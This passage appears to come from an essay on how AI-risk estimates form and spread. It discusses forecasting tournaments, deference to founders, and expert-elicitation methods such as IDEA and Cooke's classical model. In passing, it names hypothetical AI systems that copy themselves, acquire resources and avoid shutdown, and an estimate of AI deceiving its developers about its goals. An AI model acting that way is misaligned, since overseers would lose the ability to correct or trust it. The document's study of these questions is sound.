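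Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners do. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views, especially when no result will embarrass them soon. In support, they report that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

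The first finding has another explanation. Someone who thinks today's AI is harmless but a much more capable system would be deadly should give ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. The second finding is harder to explain that way. We would expect it from people who mostly talk to others as worried as themselves, although people in general often overestimate how many others agree with them.

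The format may also have made persuasion harder. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, often waiting more than a week for feedback, and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had changed their mind in many conversations but perhaps never in a comment thread. If people often persuade each other in person, the tournament would not have measured it.

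### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The last three rows cover tests of mathematics, general academic knowledge and understanding long texts.

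| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on every row, by factors of between two and four. All four results came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the factors to get about 65, and treating that as the strength of the evidence for the experts' judgement about AI, would be redundancy neglect again. The right factor may be nearer to four than to 65.

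The experts were also further off than the superforecasters when technology progressed slowly. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have expected all technology to move faster. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

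The institute also compared people's accuracy on these short-run questions with their estimates of the long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. This doesn't support the idea that worried people got their views by trusting others too easily and that this made them poor forecasters in general, because they should then have scored worse. Nor does it support the idea that their worry came from understanding the world better, which should have raised their scores.

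This result doesn't rule out either explanation, though. Thirty-eight questions, many on related subjects, give a noisy measure of a person's skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events. Since assuming little would change was a good strategy on these questions, they are a poor way to identify who would foresee an unprecedented catastrophe.

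More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is about whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent. A founder's opinion will therefore determine how that forecast is scored.

### What eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts could not settle

In April and May 2023, the institute followed up the tournament with an eight-week debate that had fewer participants and much more contact between them. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a video call with one of the eleven worried experts.

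The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe ended at 0.12 percent and the concerned group's at 20 percent. In log-odds, the gap between them shrank from 5.8 to 5.3, or about 8 percent. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, a language model that had just come out. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

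There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the concerned group's views would have changed without the debate. This is Ogburn's problem of a shared environment, and the participants noticed it themselves.

The sceptics prepared by reading a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of the founders on Ngo's list, and by questioning experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Their median estimate barely moved, which shows that a founder's arguments don't persuade everyone who studies them. But the organisers had chosen people who still doubted the danger after four months of the tournament, so people who were easier to persuade were less likely to be in the group.

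The two sides gave much closer answers about the distant future. The institute asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. These are the median answers.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
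| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, but the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. They also doubted that anything could kill every human, but this was only part of the disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100 was 32 percent, compared with 1 percent for the sceptics.

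Participants looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. The best candidate was a conclusion by METR or a similar group that, outside a laboratory, AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1 percent chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. The concerned group gave it a 25 percent chance. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement, mostly because the concerned participant would worry slightly less if no such finding appeared.

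Some events might not help, because people disagree about what they would mean. When the institute asked about a year of global economic growth above 15 percent before 2070, ten participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and the other four said it would make no difference. Some would see such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others would see it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

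### Why didn't they agree?

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann that helps to sort the possible explanations for a lasting disagreement. Rational people can't disagree if they start with the same prior beliefs, and everyone knows what the others now think and that they are rational. They may have seen different evidence, but they can infer enough about it from one another's estimates to reach agreement. So if people still disagree after eight weeks of honest discussion, they started from different priors, doubted one another's judgement or failed to reason perfectly.

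A lack of decisive evidence explains why a disagreement lasts once it exists, but it doesn't create one by itself. Two people who shared the same priors and trusted each other would settle on the same uncertain number, perhaps 5 percent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a proposal for better forecasting tournaments, that feedback on such forecasts is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. Some scientists in other adversarial collaborations reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that their joint studies had shown when each side's prediction held, but nobody can run such a study on the end of the world.

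Most of the results fit the idea that the groups had different priors. Different priors would explain why people could summarise the other side's arguments and still reject them, and why estimates were correlated across unrelated dangers. They would also explain why the groups often agreed about AI's near future, where there is more evidence to outweigh a prior, but not about extinction.

Trust in one's own group, unlike priors, explains how much each side would change its estimates if its peers changed their minds. The concerned group's question about this named five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo. If at least three of them halved their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs, and one explained that these researchers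 "seem to think very differently to me". But the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if superforecasters became much more worried.

The size of this change suggests more than deference. A person who only copied the researchers would halve their own estimate, to about 12 percent. A drop to 6 percent makes sense if the participant would take the researchers' change of mind as a sign of a real breakthrough. Rosenberg and colleagues also think participants mostly expected their peers to be reacting to new information. But these were ten-minute forecasts about an imaginary event, and people may not know how they would really react.

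Trust also didn't make the groups uniform. At the end of the project, the sceptics' estimates still ranged from 0.0001 to 2 percent and the concerned group's from 2.4 to 55 percent, so if each group had a party line, its members did not follow it closely.

Both projects are good evidence that argument rarely changes the minds of people who have already taken a side, but they began after participants had formed their different priors, so they can't show where those priors came from. A participant who expects advanced AI to treat humans as humans have treated large mammals may have thought so since childhood, or may have learned it from a founder's book ten years earlier.

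### Studies that could separate the explanations

Researchers can measure deference by randomly assigning different names to the same argument. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* shows why the assignment must be random. People who believed they were debating an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who believed their opponent was human, but they may have decided who their opponent was after being persuaded. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought the AI was human, which suggests that much of the persuasion came from the arguments themselves.

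For AI risk, a study could randomly give people one of four texts.

| | No name | Founder's name |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | A | B |
| Estimate and argument | C | D |

The difference between A and B would show how much people defer when they have only a number. The difference between A and C would show the effect of the argument, and the difference between C and D would show how much the name adds once people have read the argument. If people defer sensibly, the name should matter less in the bottom row, because the argument already contains much of what the founder knows. If the name matters just as much there, readers are probably counting the founder's reasons twice.

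The researchers could avoid deceiving readers by having a founder and a little-known researcher both sign the same text, then showing each reader only one of the signatures. The text would have to be new, since people who know the field would recognise a famous argument even without the name.

Estimates of AI risk vary so much that detecting a difference of two percentage points between two groups would take about 2,100 people in each. Asking everyone for an estimate before they read the text, as well as after, would reduce that to about 400 per group if the two answers had a correlation of 0.9.

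Panels could show how beliefs change outside an experiment. A panel would ask the same people every few months for their estimates, what they had read and whom they had talked to. Timing alone can't prove influence, as the two-bridge-jumpers problem shows, but some events would be unusually informative. If a panel had been running when Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", researchers could have checked whether the essay's readers became more worried than similar people who hadn't seen it. If Garfinkel is right that the essay contained few real arguments, a sudden increase in worry among its readers would have been hard to explain except by deference or the emotional force of the writing.

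Records of what people believed before they entered the field would help measure selection, especially if courses and fellowships also kept the answers of applicants they rejected. In the example of the five lineages, suppose that members' estimates on arrival, grouped by the lineage they later joined, already had a between-group variance of 1.4. Sorting would then probably explain most of the final 1.5. If the variance on arrival was only 0.1, something that happened after they joined must have caused most of the difference between lineages.

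Many applicants will already have read the founders by the time they fill in an application form. Surveying people before they have heard of the subject would be better but expensive. If one student in a hundred later joins the field, researchers would have to survey ten thousand students to include a hundred future members. Asking applicants what they have read and when would be cheaper, but people don't remember very reliably how they came to believe something.

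Randomly assigning mentors would be the most direct test of lineage. A fellowship could ask applicants and mentors to list everyone they would be happy to work with, then draw lots among the acceptable matches. Students' traits would then not affect which of their acceptable mentors they got. Suppose one group of mentors puts the risk at 50 percent and another at 5 percent, a difference of 2.9 in log-odds. If their fellows were 0.6 apart a year later, the mentors would have passed on about a fifth of their disagreement. Some of that effect would come from good arguments and some from deference, and measuring each share would still require the experiment with names.

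## How can a field check and correct its estimates?

Randomly assigning mentors would take years, and people will keep publishing estimates of AI risk in the meantime. Researchers in fields such as conservation have long relied on expert opinion where data were missing, and have developed quicker ways to stop one expert's view from influencing the others unnoticed. Some of these methods would work for AI risk with little change. Others need questions that will be answered soon, which makes them hard to use for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

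### Private estimates before discussion

In the Delphi method, a facilitator sends experts a private questionnaire, returns a summary of the answers without names, and asks everyone to answer again. After a few rounds, the mean or median of the last answers becomes the group's estimate. The experts can't defer to the founder's answer because they don't know which one it is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites an experiment in which people who saw each other's figures or arguments between rounds gave more accurate answers than people who saw neither.

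But people still follow the crowd when answers are anonymous. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that people influenced each other substantially even when they saw only an anonymous summary and the questions were purely logical. Group performance depended strongly on a question's trickiness, meaning how likely people were to be confident of a wrong answer.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Before answering again, they saw the average answer of the twelve people in their session on two questions, everybody's answers on two, and no one else's answers on the other two.

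When students could see other people's answers, the answers moved closer together, but the group as a whole became hardly any more accurate. The truth tended to fall nearer the edge of the range of answers, so an outsider who trusted the range would have been misled. The students also became more confident without good reason.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a more encouraging result from a larger experiment. Becker and colleagues recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them into networks of 40. In some networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw those neighbours' average answer. In others, one central person had far more connections than anyone else. The groups with equal connections became more accurate. The groups with a central person moved towards that person's belief, so they improved only when this pulled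 them towards the truth.

More accurate people tend to change their answers less, so in an equal network the others' answers gradually move towards theirs. Becker thinks Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect an improvement, and their data did show a slight one.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people's first answers were enormous, groups in which some members had extra influence tended to do better than groups whose members had equal influence, because those answers then distorted the result less. But the paper's model assumes that every member is equally likely to be the influential one. A founder isn't a random member of a field, so the finding is a weak argument for letting founders lead the discussion.

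Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show that if we measure errors by their squares, then

change in average individual error = change in the error of the group's average + change in variance

Suppose the true answer is 8, and two people guess 0 and 20. Their guesses are off by 8 and 12, but their average is 10, which is off by only 2. After talking, both settle on 12. Each person is now off by only 4, but the error of their average has grown from 2 to 4. The mean squared error of their individual guesses fell by 88, because the variance fell by 100 while the squared error of their average rose by 12.

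Answers moved closer together in 90 percent of the 2,236 trials that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed, and people usually became more accurate even when their group's average got worse. Researchers who want to be right should therefore talk to each other, but an outsider who wants to use their average should collect their estimates before they talk.

### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) collects estimates before and after discussion. Each expert studies the questions and privately gives a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. The experts then see the group's anonymous answers and discuss the reasons for them. The facilitator asks people with extreme estimates to explain them, but doesn't ask anyone to agree. Everyone then privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator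 averages the second estimates.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol with questions about the Great Barrier Reef that monitoring teams would answer within months, such as how many starfish divers would count on one reef. Seventy-six people in eight groups completed the first round, and 58 completed the second.

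| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical group's error score | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of true values inside a typical group's 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

(Lower error scores are better.)

The typical individual's error score after discussion was 0.035, worse than the typical score from averaging a group's private estimates before discussion. Averaging all 58 people's estimates did no better than averaging those of five to nine people, as we would expect if their errors were correlated.

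Discussion helped partly by exposing misunderstandings. One participant had entered 60 starfish instead of 0.6, and two questions turned out to be ambiguous. Catching such problems would alone make the method useful for surveys of AI risk, where people often interpret the same question differently without realising it. Participants rarely gave in to the group. They changed their best guess on a median of three questions out of thirteen, and about two-thirds of a typical person's changes were improvements. But the study had no control group, so participants might have improved just as much if Hemming and colleagues had only asked them to think again.

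*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* also reports that IDEA groups have accurately predicted which published findings other researchers could replicate, though the paper comes from people who helped develop the method. IDEA also takes time. The reef study lasted five weeks, and almost a quarter of the participants left after the first round.

### Independent impressions

A private first round shows what people think before the group's discussion, but someone who took a founder's estimate from a book five years ago will still enter that estimate. A survey can get closer to people's own judgement by asking for two numbers, their independent impression and their final belief.

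Researchers' independent impressions can differ a great deal from the estimates they report after deferring to a founder. Suppose four researchers have independent impressions of 2, 5, 5 and 10 percent, and a founder says 60 percent. Each of the four moves halfway towards the founder in log-odds before answering a survey, so they report about 15, 22, 22 and 29 percent. The survey's median, including the founder, is 22 percent, but the median of the independent impressions is 5 percent. An outsider who saw only the survey could not tell that the two medians differed.

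There is little direct evidence that people can separate the two numbers. Hinton has given both, but someone who learned to think about AI from a founder's book can't easily subtract that book's influence. Asking for an estimate early, as in IDEA, and recording it is more reliable. Instructors of an introductory course could ask students for an estimate in the first week and another in the last.

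Asking for a second number takes almost no effort, but publishing both has drawbacks. Journalists will probably quote whichever is more dramatic, and people might exaggerate their independent impression to seem original. A person deciding what to do should normally still use the adjusted number. The independent impression is useful to other people, who need to know what each opinion adds to the rest.

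### Weighting experts by test questions

In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise usefully predicted accuracy, and nobody had recommended the most accurate participants. A survey organiser could test the experts and give more weight to those who do well, rather than rely on reputation.

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed the best-known method for checking experts' estimates, the "classical model". Experts answer the questions that matter along with test questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will, but the experts don't. In the usual version, an expert gives three values for each quantity, which they judge to have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of being too high. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, and over many questions the truth should fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.

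Call these expected shares pᵢ and the shares that actually occur sᵢ. For N questions, the organiser calculates

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would by chance get a D at least as large as the expert's. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts with very low calibration scores get no weight.

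Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. For the first, five true values fall in each of the two middle ranges, which gives a calibration score of 0.55. For the second, three fall below the expert's lowest value, three above the highest and two in each middle range. The second expert was 90 percent sure of ranges that missed six of the ten true values, and gets a score of about 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 300 times as much weight as the second.

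Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally in all but one of those studies. But this comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the method. The quantities the experts were hired to estimate would provide a fairer test, but they rarely become known. Researchers can instead set the weights with some of the test questions and check them on the rest, though some researchers still doubt that the method does better than equal weights. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, also call the method "fairly demanding" to carry out.

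For AI catastrophe, the test questions would have to be about something else, such as AI systems' scores on benchmarks next year. A person can answer these well and still be wrong about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so weighting people by accuracy would probably have changed the average only slightly, or at random. Steep weights are also dangerous because one or two people can end up deciding the result, much as a founder might.

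The method suits questions that data bear on more directly, such as how quickly companies will automate AI research. It would also identify people whose ranges are too narrow, the most common fault in the older fields.

### Hiding the answer

Some physicists measuring the speed of light stopped looking for faults once their result was near the accepted value. Test questions probably wouldn't have exposed them. Blind analysis removes the temptation to stop early, because it hides the result until researchers have finished looking for faults.

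The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The result depended on a very precise clock, which two people outside the team set slightly off its usual frequency. They kept the exact setting secret, so anyone who calculated the result got a number that was wrong by an unknown amount. The team learned the setting in February 2021, after it had agreed on its corrections. The result closely matched one from Brookhaven National Laboratory about twenty years earlier. Without the secret setting, a sceptic could have suspected the team of making corrections only until its result matched Brookhaven's.

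Most of the evidence that blind analysis makes results more accurate is indirect. One example is Bailey's comparison of laboratories that didn't know the expected answer. Blinding may keep a team from seeing a strange result, which can be the first sign of a broken instrument. The team also has to decide in advance what it will do if somebody finds a mistake after the result is known.

Many people estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, and they can see the product while they choose the probabilities. Five steps at 50 percent each give about 3 percent, while five at 60 percent give about 8 percent. Someone who expects the answer to be 8 percent can therefore get there through small changes that each seem reasonable. An organiser could make this harder by asking different people about each step, telling them to assume that the earlier steps had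 happened, and multiplying the answers only at the end.

Before running an experiment on an AI system, researchers could also write down how much each possible result would change their estimate. This would make it harder to dismiss a surprising result as irrelevant afterwards.

### Paying for criticism

None of these methods helps if, as Sempere complained, nobody has put enough work into the case against the founders' view. Two of the field's main funders have tried to pay for that work.

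In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who led the FTX Future Fund, announced prizes for work that would change the fund's assumptions about AI. Beckstead published personal probabilities for three claims and said how far an entry would have to move them to win a prize.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | To win $500,000, move it to | To win $1.5 million, move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI causes an existential catastrophe, if people develop AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
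| People develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| People develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

The design had strengths. The fund publicly committed to numbers, so readers could see what would count as changing its mind. On catastrophe, sceptics had the easier target, because winning the top prize meant either lowering Beckstead's odds by a factor of about 6 or raising them by a factor of 17. Beckstead also saw that people might not trust funders who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters would therefore read some of the most popular entries and could recommend a prize of at least $200,000 for one that the fund had wrongly passed over.

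The fund itself still judged which entrants had changed its mind, and it didn't promise to read every entry. It would rely partly on people it trusted to pick out entries that deserved attention, so a critic those people didn't know might have had trouble getting the fund to consider their entry.

We can't tell whether the design would have worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Critics who had already spent weeks on an entry were among those who lost out.

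Open Philanthropy started a smaller contest in March 2023. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it attracted 135 entries, six of which won between $25,000 and $50,000. The winners were mostly sceptical. One argued from interest rates that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI within thirty years, and another estimated a less than 1 percent chance that an AI would by default deceive its developers about its goals. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

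The contest produced criticism, but it is much less clear that it changed anyone's estimate. In the forum comments on *Announcing the Winners*, readers asked how much the judges had changed their views. Schukraft replied that the entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton", and that a contest for the best challenges would naturally reward people more sceptical than the judges. One reader, who had published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, couldn't work out which part of the essay had impressed the judges. Another was upset because the prizes made Open Philanthropy look less worried than it was.

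The judges may have already known most of the arguments and accounted for them, in which case they were right not to change their estimates. Or they may have been too attached to their views to change them. If each judge had published an estimate before and after reading each winning entry, with a sentence on what had changed, readers would at least know which arguments the judges had found weak.

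The six prizes were also small for the task, totalling $225,000, or about $1,700 per entry. That can pay for an essay by someone who already has an objection, but few people would give up a year's salary to develop a new one for a small chance of $50,000. A funder who wanted a strong case against its own views could hire a few capable sceptics for several years and have someone else judge their work.

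### Testing how much depends on one lineage

Anyone with a survey's data can check how much its result depends on one group. Suppose twelve people estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Eight belong to one lineage and say 40 percent, two belong to a second and say 10 percent, and two belong to a third and say 5 percent.

| Calculation | Median |
|---|---|
| All twelve people | 40% |
| One vote for each lineage | 10% |
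| Without the lineage of eight | 7.5% |
| Without either one of the lineages of two | 40% |

The median of 40 percent depends entirely on the largest lineage. Removing eight people from a survey of twelve is drastic, so the analyst should also try removing eight at random. There are 495 ways to do this, and only 17, about 3 percent, bring the median down to 7.5 percent. In 59 percent of cases it stays at 40. The drop therefore comes from removing that lineage in particular.

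A lineage may be large because its case is good, so 10 percent is not necessarily the corrected answer with the founder's influence removed. Suppose the field once had four people in each lineage, with the same three estimates, so the median was 10 percent. Then two people from each of the other lineages checked the first lineage's argument, found that it was right, and joined. The median rose to 40 percent because four people had learned something. Counting one vote per lineage would ignore what they learned and still give 10 percent.

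The first lineage could also have grown because its founder had more money and hired four people who already agreed. The survey results would be the same, but 40 percent would deserve much less trust. An outsider can't use the check to tell these two histories apart, but can learn from it that the answer depends on whether the first lineage is right. That lineage's arguments are therefore the ones to examine.

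The result also depends on how the analyst groups people into lineages. If the eight people work at two organisations, and the analyst counts each organisation as a lineage, one vote per lineage gives a median of 25 percent instead of 10. Real people also have several teachers and read several founders, so they may fit more than one lineage. An analyst should choose the grouping rule before seeing the estimates, then repeat the check with lineages based on mentors, funders and the first book people read about the subject.

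A result that passes all these checks could still depend on a single source. If the founders of all three lineages took their main argument from the same earlier writer, removing any one lineage would leave that argument in the other two.

### A proposed code for AI safety research

In July 2026 Navaie proposed the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), a set of eight principles for all AI safety research. Researchers should register their hypotheses in advance, publish failures as well as successes, disclose their funding, and arrange at least one independent attempt to break any major safety claim. They should also keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know, and label conjecture as conjecture. A reviewer scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. The reviewer can allow researchers to withhold dangerous details if they explain what they left out and why.

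Two of these rules would directly help counter founder effects. An outside group that tries to break a result may notice what everyone trained in the same place has missed, and labeling conjecture makes it harder for a founder's guess to become common knowledge. The field doesn't seem to do this already. Even allowing for Navaie's tiny pilot sample, the share of alignment papers that cite an outside check of their main claim is probably below about 28 percent.

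There is less evidence that the code would work. In a trial on eight papers, reviewers' scores agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). So reviewers can apply the rules consistently, but nobody has shown that papers that follow the rules are more often right. The first laboratory to follow them would also do a lot of extra work that its competitors could skip. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and looks to institutions to solve it.

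A more serious difficulty is that the code is stricter about reassuring findings than about alarming ones. Navaie wants people to scrutinise every claim that a system is safe as though it were false. This is sensible when deciding whether to release a system, because wrongly calling it safe could be disastrous, but it could bias an estimate of the risk upwards. Suppose researchers publish ten reassuring findings and ten alarming ones of equal weight, and three of each are wrong. If reviewers catch every mistake in the reassuring findings and nobody checks the alarming ones, seven reassuring findings and ten alarming ones will remain, instead of seven of each.

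If a field's founders were unusually worried, checking only the reassuring claims would tend to confirm their view. Reviewers should therefore try as hard to refute alarming claims as reassuring ones, at least when the aim is to estimate a probability.

ECAISA also applies mostly to claims about experiments and systems, not to the estimates themselves. Reviewers could qualify as "independent" under its rules even if they had learned the subject from the same founder as the researchers they were checking.

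### What a survey should publish

An outsider can't run the lineage check, or allow for selection, without knowing who answered the survey. Some surveys already publish part of this information. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, an IDEA exercise on AI and human enhancement, reports that its 33 participants were found through the project team and then through people already recruited, so many of them may know each other. Hemming and colleagues reported that, of their 76 participants, 30 came from the researchers' professional networks, 18 from other people's recommendations, 16 from a conference, and the rest by other routes.

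A survey of AI risk should publish at least the following.

- **How the organisers found the respondents.** This includes how many people they invited, through which contacts, and how many answered.
- **What the respondents had read.** A short list of well-known books, courses and essays would do, with a question about which came first. If the organisers sent out any material, they should publish it and say who saw it before answering.
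- **Who trained, employs and funds them.** Mentors and funders matter most for the lineage check, and respondents should be able to name more than one of each.
- **The exact question.** Readers need the event, the deadline, any conditions and the form of the answer. They also need to know whether the organisers asked for an independent impression or a final belief.

Respondents may not want to reveal all this, because in a survey of 59 leaders, the names of a mentor and a funder could be enough to identify someone who had answered in confidence. The organisers could instead publish broad categories, or give the full data to an outside analyst who runs the checks and publishes only the medians. They have no such reason to withhold the survey question, since it doesn't identify anyone.
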